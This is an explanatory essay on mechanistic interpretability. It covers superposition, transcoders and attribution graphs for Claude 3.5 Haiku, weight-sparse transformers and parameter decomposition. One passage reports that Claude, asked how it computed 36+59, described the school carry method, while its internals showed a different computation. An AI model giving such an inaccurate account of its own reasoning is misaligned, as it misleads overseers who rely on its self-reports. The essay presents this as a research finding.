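Explaining how a small model chooses between two names took a great deal of work. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that such work is worthwhile because we need to know a network's *functional organisation*, or how its components work together to produce its behaviour. Many methods of explaining AI answer a narrower question, such as which parts of an image influenced one decision. Kästner and Crook think that even many such answers would not tell us how the network will respond to unfamiliar inputs, and nobody can test every input in advance.

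Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. No one had expected this from ordinary testing, and a method that highlighted the label as important would not explain why CLIP classified the image by the label rather than the fruit. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to understand and to predict in other cases.

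AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) doubts that this can work for large models. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. If a text that short could capture what the model does, the commentary argues, we could probably have built a far smaller model. Much of the model's size may be needed for cases that no simple rule covers. A short explanation would leave out these cases, and dangerous failures often occur in them.

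In reply to a similar worry, Kästner and Crook say that nobody proposes to explain the weights one at a time. Patterns can involve many weights and recur throughout a network, as the adders do in the multiplier c6288. Researchers found a circuit for detecting curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. The circuit has more than 50,000 weights, but they could describe its method in a few sentences. One of them then set the weights of a new network by hand according to that description, and the network responded to images much as the original circuit did. This is good evidence that the description was right, although detecting curves is a small part of what the classifier does.

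The argument that a short explanation would allow a smaller model also assumes that an explanation must contain enough detail to rebuild the system. An explanation by function usually leaves out some of that detail, as the clockmaker's explanation left out the tooth counts. "Discard the repeated name and output the other" can be a good explanation of what the heads do even though it leaves out the weights they need to do it.

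The point about rare cases is harder to answer. The three-step procedure gives the right name every time, while GPT-2 occasionally gets it wrong, and the circuit's scores varied greatly between sentences. AI Frontiers cites a similar result from a model with 70 billion weights. Researchers spent months finding the parts responsible for one task, but those parts performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Kästner and Crook accept that understanding a network's organisation will not let us predict everything it does in use, and claim only that it lets us predict more than isolated explanations can.

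AI Frontiers recommends starting from patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather systems rather than single molecules. Williams and colleagues would still call this mechanistic explanation, because mechanisms exist at many levels and the lowest has no special status. But a higher-level description can also leave out rare cases. We can run the model to find out what it does in a rare case, but only if we already know which input to try.

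## Networks rewritten or trained to have simpler parts

The attention heads of GPT-2 were convenient to study because the model's designers had already defined them as separate parts. Neurons are just as clearly separated and follow a simpler law. But many neurons in language models are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to different and often unrelated concepts (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025, *Unboxing the Black Box*). We know the component law of such a neuron exactly, but we can learn little from it about what the neuron is doing at any moment. Any single function we ascribe to the neuron will be wrong for much of the text that activates it.

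Researchers have responded by changing the parts. Some rewrite a network's activations in terms of learned features, some train networks with very few connections, and some split the trained weights into simpler pieces. In each case, the new parts may follow laws that hold for any input, or they may only have labels that fit the inputs examined so far.

### Five inputs in two numbers

A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. A toy network shows how this could work. It compresses five inputs into two numbers and then estimates all five inputs from those two numbers.

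We can draw the two numbers as a point on a flat surface. Each input pushes the point in its own direction, and the five directions are 72 degrees apart. Five output neurons use the same five directions as their weights. Suppose each direction has a length of 1.2 and only the first input is on, with a value of 1. The weighted sums at the five outputs are then 1.44, 0.44, −1.16, −1.16 and 0.44. If each neuron has a bias of −0.44 and turns negative results into zero, the outputs are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which is correct.

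The arrangement fails when several inputs are on at the same time. With the first and third inputs both at 1, the network outputs about 0.45 for the second input and 0 for the rest. So superposition is useful only if most concepts are absent most of the time, which is probably true of ordinary text.

The first of the two numbers changes with all five inputs and the second with four of them, so neither has a function we could state in a phrase, but each of the five directions does. Researchers call such directions *features* and try to use them as parts instead of neurons.

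### Learning the features

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network used to find these directions. Its first layer turns a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, and its second layer approximately rebuilds the activations from that list. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activations and having many active numbers in the list. For the toy network, a good autoencoder would turn the two numbers into five, with only one active at a time in the simplest cases.

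An autoencoder describes the activations at one place in a model, but not how the model computes them. A *transcoder* has the same form, but it predicts the output of a layer of neurons from the layer's input, so it can replace the layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a *cross-layer transcoder* in *Circuit Tracing*, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Each feature follows a simple law. It outputs a weighted sum of the numbers it reads, or 0 if that sum is below a threshold.

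Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained transcoders for an 18-layer test model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. The largest transcoder for the test model had 10 million features, and the largest for Claude had 30 million.

### From a replacement model to a labelled graph

A *replacement model* has a transcoder in place of every layer of neurons but keeps the original attention heads. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The researchers excluded prompts that the original got wrong or where it was more than 80% confident, so the figure describes the less obvious cases. Errors in each layer carry over to the next and can grow.

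The researchers therefore built a *local* replacement model for each prompt they studied. At every layer and position, they added an error term equal to the difference between the neurons' actual output and the transcoder's prediction. They also fixed the attention weights, and the divisors the model uses to rescale its lists of numbers, at their values in the original run. The local model then gives exactly the same output as the original, however bad the transcoder is, because the error terms supply whatever the features miss. On other prompts it may be far from the original, just as a straight line that touches a curve at one point may be far from the curve elsewhere.

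With these quantities fixed, the sum that a feature compares with its threshold is made up of separate contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. The contribution of an earlier feature is

activation of the earlier feature × weight of the connection between them

An *attribution graph* shows these contributions as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the less important ones. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph accounted for. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows may remain. The researchers then read text that activates each feature, label the feature, and group features that do similar jobs. They tried several ways to automate the grouping, but none was good enough for all their cases.

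The procedure therefore combines both kinds of explanation. The arrows are derived within the local replacement model, and people afterwards add labels that assign functions to the parts.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku contains one path for the approximate size of the answer and another for its last digit. In the first, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds another for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds one for sums near 92. In the second, a feature for adding a number that ends in 9 feeds one that the researchers label "_6 + _9", which is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. This feeds a feature for sums that end in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

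We can derive from the law of a feature why the graph needs steps like "_6 + _9". Suppose a single feature could detect that two numbers add up to 5, using only separate contributions from each number. If g is the contribution of the first number and h that of the second, the feature has to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so g(1) + h(4) and g(2) + h(3) are both above its threshold. But

g(1) + h(4) + g(2) + h(3) = g(1) + h(3) + g(2) + h(4)

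Then at least one of g(1) + h(3) and g(2) + h(4) must also be above the threshold, so the feature would be wrongly active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Some features have to respond to particular combinations before any feature can represent the total.

To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of groups of features in the original model. Reversing the features for the final 6 of 36 disrupted the last-digit path and left the path for size mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from the exact digits.

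In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude how it got 95. Claude answered that it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before, so Claude's answer describes the method taught at school and not the one in the graph. Explaining every adder chip as a ripple-carry adder is the same kind of mistake.

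### Whether the labels hold on other inputs

For two-digit addition, the researchers could check each feature's label against every case by plotting the feature's activity for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Such a plot is in effect a truth table that gives the feature's full response within this range.

The label "_6 + _9" also fits text that has little to do with arithmetic problems. In a list of references, the feature was active just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped the feature for "_9 + _9", the model predicted 1998. The "_6 + _9" feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6. Nobody chose the label with journals in mind, so this is good evidence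 that it describes something the feature does in general.

But the addition features can supply either the final answer or an intermediate result, depending on the rest of the prompt. Given "(4 + 5) * 3 ==", the model correctly continues with 27. The features for 4 + 5 push it towards answering 9, but other features, which respond to longer calculations, cause it to use the 9 in the multiplication.

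The graphs' error terms have no labels and no incoming arrows, so we cannot trace where they came from. Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why a head attended where it did. In GPT-2's circuit for completing a sentence with the right name, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where later heads attend, so a graph of this kind would not explain the step that most needs explaining. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also point out that some of their checks were bound to succeed because of how they carried out the interventions, and they regard effects on the model's final output as the best evidence.

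Ameisen and colleagues found that reading the connections between features directly from the transcoder's weights, without using prompts, is often misleading. Two features that are never active on the same text can have a large weight between them because millions of features share the same limited space, an effect the researchers call *interference*. When they adjusted the weights using statistics on which features are active together, many more of the connections made sense, but the adjustment also made some connections with tiny weights look important. The law of each feature holds for every input, but we still need to know which inputs occur to tell which connections matter.

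### Whether another training run would find the same features

Training a second autoencoder on the same model may produce different features. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Leask and others as showing that autoencoder features are not a unique way to decompose a model's activity. They also cite 2026 work by Gerasimov and others, in which individual features varied between separately trained autoencoders but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible.

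A *subspace* is everything one can reach by combining certain directions. On a map, north and east together reach every point, and so do north-east and north-west. Similarly, two autoencoders could learn entirely different directions that combine to give the same subspace of the model's activity.

If this result is general, "the model keeps information about the final digit in this subspace" is a safer claim than "this feature means a final digit of 6". That would weaken attribution graphs, because their nodes are individual features. Grouping similar features by hand may help a little, since a group could persist when its members change. The experiments on *Polymer* don't depend on the features being unique, because they show that changing the model's activity in a certain direction changes the year, whatever other directions someone might have chosen.

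### Training with most weights at zero

A transcoder is a separate network that imitates part of the original, and the imitation may be inaccurate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI avoided this problem by training a model whose own parts are simpler. After every training step, they set all but the largest values in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few incoming and outgoing connections, so its law is short enough for a person to read.

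The researchers trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that performed well when they fixed every part outside it at its average activation. One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same mark that opened it, single or double, as Python requires.

The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works as follows:

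1. One neuron in an early layer is positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. Another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
3. A later attention head uses the output of the first neuron to decide where to attend, so it attends to the opening mark.
4. The head copies the output of the second neuron to the current position, where a positive number favours a double mark and a negative number a single one.

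As a made-up example, suppose the opening mark gets an attention score of 8 and nine other tokens each get 0. The mark then gets e⁸ ÷ (e⁸ + 9), or 99.7%, of the attention. If the second neuron outputs 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one, and 0 at the other tokens, the head delivers 0.997 for a double mark and −0.997 for a single one. Almost everything in the functional description corresponds to a connection, and we can derive the right answer from those connections.

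Another circuit shows why the law is useful as well as the label. The circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head attends equally to all the tokens so far and averages a signal that marks opening brackets. A later head checks whether the average is high enough to mean that one list is inside another. A natural label for the circuit would be "counts how deeply the lists are nested".

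But an average also depends on the number of tokens. If the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, one bracket among 10 tokens gives 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 would separate them. Two brackets among 40 tokens give only 0.05. The model should therefore omit the second closing bracket when a nested list is long, and it does, even with all its parts in place. Gao and colleagues found the same weakness in ordinary models of similar ability. They could also make the sparse model close a simple list twice by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it. No one would have expected either mistake from the label "counts nesting depth".

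### How far the sparse circuits generalise

On average, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the rest of the model did not contain a complete backup.

The labels are less reliable outside the chosen tasks. The two neurons and the parts of the attention head in the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. When the researchers checked the nodes across all the training text, they found that some had exactly one meaning but others did not. The bracket circuit is harder still, because its six main channels have 283 connections and parts left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. The researchers thought it would be difficult to trace without knowing the task in advance.

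*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and looks for explanations of single weights. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models passed its checks, far more than in an ordinary comparison model. This is encouraging for attempts to derive a model's behaviour from its weights, although the paper notes that in general one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

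Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both, but the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the model simple. They think sparse models are unlikely to ever match the most advanced models.

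They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two together with *bridges*, small networks that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change for the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary.

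### Splitting the weights themselves

*Parameter decomposition* starts from a finished model and looks for simpler parts in its weights. The weights between one list of numbers and the next form a grid, or matrix, and we can write any matrix as a sum of simpler ones in endless ways. The method searches for a sum whose parts are as simple as possible, with each input needing as few of them as possible.

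In most recent versions, each part reads one direction and writes one direction. If part c reads direction v_c and writes direction u_c, the matrix W turns an input x into

Wx = (v₁·x)u₁ + (v₂·x)u₂ + …

where v·x measures how far x extends in the direction v. The five-input toy network has an obvious decomposition of this kind. Each part reads one of the five inputs and writes that input's direction on the flat surface. When only one input is on, only one part is needed.

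*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the approach with a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition, which assumes that a network's weights are the sum of its mechanisms. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) write in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that the method was hard to use because each part took up as much memory as the whole network, and the researcher had to choose in advance how many parts the network would use for an input. The method also estimated each part's importance in a way that is often inaccurate.

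The replacement method trains small networks to predict an importance g, between 0 and 1, for every part on every input. It then multiplies each part by a random number between g and 1 and checks that the network's output stays the same. A part with an importance of 1 is therefore left unchanged, while a part with an importance of 0 can be multiplied by anything from 0 to 1. A penalty on g makes the method treat as many parts as possible as unimportant.

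They tested this on toy networks. For the network with five inputs, the program used only five of the 20 parts available for the input weights. Their directions were correct to three decimal places and their lengths to within about 1%, whereas the older method had made them about 10% too short. The researchers then inserted a step that passes the two middle numbers on unchanged. The new method found two more parts for this step, seven in all, and the older method failed.

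A harder test used a network that had to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. The new method split the neurons' incoming weights into 100 parts, one for each function, and found that the outgoing weights act as a single block. The older method had split the outgoing weights into 100 parts too. The researchers had not been sure of the right answer beforehand, and they preferred the new result partly because it reproduced the network's calculations more closely, so this test is less independent than the one with five inputs.

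### Making explanations of different inputs add up

Random removal is meant to rule out sets of parts that only work as a lookup table. Such a set has a separate part for every training example, and each part gives the right output for its own example when all the others are absent. The set reproduces the model perfectly on those examples but has nothing to do with how the model works. It fails when the unimportant parts can be present in any combination, because parts made for other examples would make the output wrong.

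The same condition allows explanations to be combined. If one set of parts is enough for one input and another set is enough for a second input, both sets together should still give the right output for each. A researcher could then build an account of the whole model from accounts of single inputs. The condition comes close to requiring that connecting a part does not change what it does.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter version to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. Besides removing parts at random, their program searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage, and trains the parts to withstand it. The model's 24 matrices, not counting those that convert tokens to and from numbers, gave about 10,000 parts in regular use. The model needed an average of 205 of them at each position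 in a text.

The table compares the original model with versions made from these parts. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The last column gives the share of its total training computation that the original had used when it predicted as well as each version.

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
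| Unimportant parts reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

At a loss of 2.71, a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 6.7%, compared with about 5.3% at a loss of 2.94. The parts therefore account for most of what the model does, though the last reductions in a language model's loss take a lot of training.

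The condition on removals holds only partly. After 20 steps of searching for damaging removals, the predictions differed from the original's by 0.83 on a standard measure that is 0 for identical predictions. The difference was 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320. So removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts severely damages the output. The researchers do not want complete resistance to such searches, because a thorough enough search can always exploit small random effects in parts that are not really in use. But they don't know how much resistance is enough for explanations to add up.

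One of their examples shows what goes wrong without such a search. The model had to continue "< u , v" with a closing angle bracket, and gave it a probability of 55%. A circuit of 14 parts predicted the bracket correctly with everything else removed, but failed completely when the program put back the worst combination of other parts. The researchers call the 14 parts a very incomplete account of the computation.

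### What the new parts do

The parts often don't match the model's own divisions, such as attention heads. Wang and colleagues had called certain heads in GPT-2 previous token heads, and one head in this smaller model seemed to be one too. But a single pair of parts, one affecting which position attention comes from and the other which position it goes to, was responsible for attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the pair's contribution eliminated that attention in all of them. It would have been a mistake to ascribe the function to one head, and ablating that head alone might not have revealed the mistake.

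Because a part has a direction that it reads and a direction that it writes, we can also predict the effect of changing either one. The researchers chose a part that was active at the start of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and changed what it wrote so that the model would continue with "o", making a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text. A standard retraining method did better when given 947 examples. The researchers admit that they picked a favourable case, but the edit still tests the part's law as well as its label.

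Parameter decomposition also seems less prone to inventing parts. When the researchers allowed transcoders more features, the number in use grew roughly in proportion. Their own method used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts whether they allowed it half as many as in the main experiment or four times as many. (This count leaves out parts that are hardly ever active.)

Bushnaq and colleagues use the parts to draw attribution graphs, which show how strongly one part influenced another on a given input. This is not yet a full derivation, because nobody can calculate the model's output from such a graph without running the model. To do so, researchers would need to describe how the parts interact inside the neurons, where the fixed function f makes the effect of one part depend on the others.

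Larger models have required a compromise. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that the weights alone don't determine which of the many possible decompositions is right, so they learn features of the activations and parts of the weights together, linking each part to one feature. They also train the parts to reproduce the output of the matrix they belong to instead of that of the whole model.

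This let them decompose a matrix in Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights, although they decomposed only one matrix in each of the three models they compared. To test the parts found in Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion weights, they asked a language model to pick the odd one out of five texts, four on which a part was active and one taken from another part. It succeeded 62% of the time for their parts and 20% for parts found by the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, which is no better than guessing. In GPT-2, they found parts that do the same jobs as several heads in the circuit of Wang and colleagues.

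These tests mostly concern labels. Cao and colleagues also tried requiring that the parts withstand removal in different combinations, which was supposed to make explanations of separate inputs fit together. This had mixed or harmful effects, so they left it out. The parts in the largest models are easy to label, but they were trained without this requirement.
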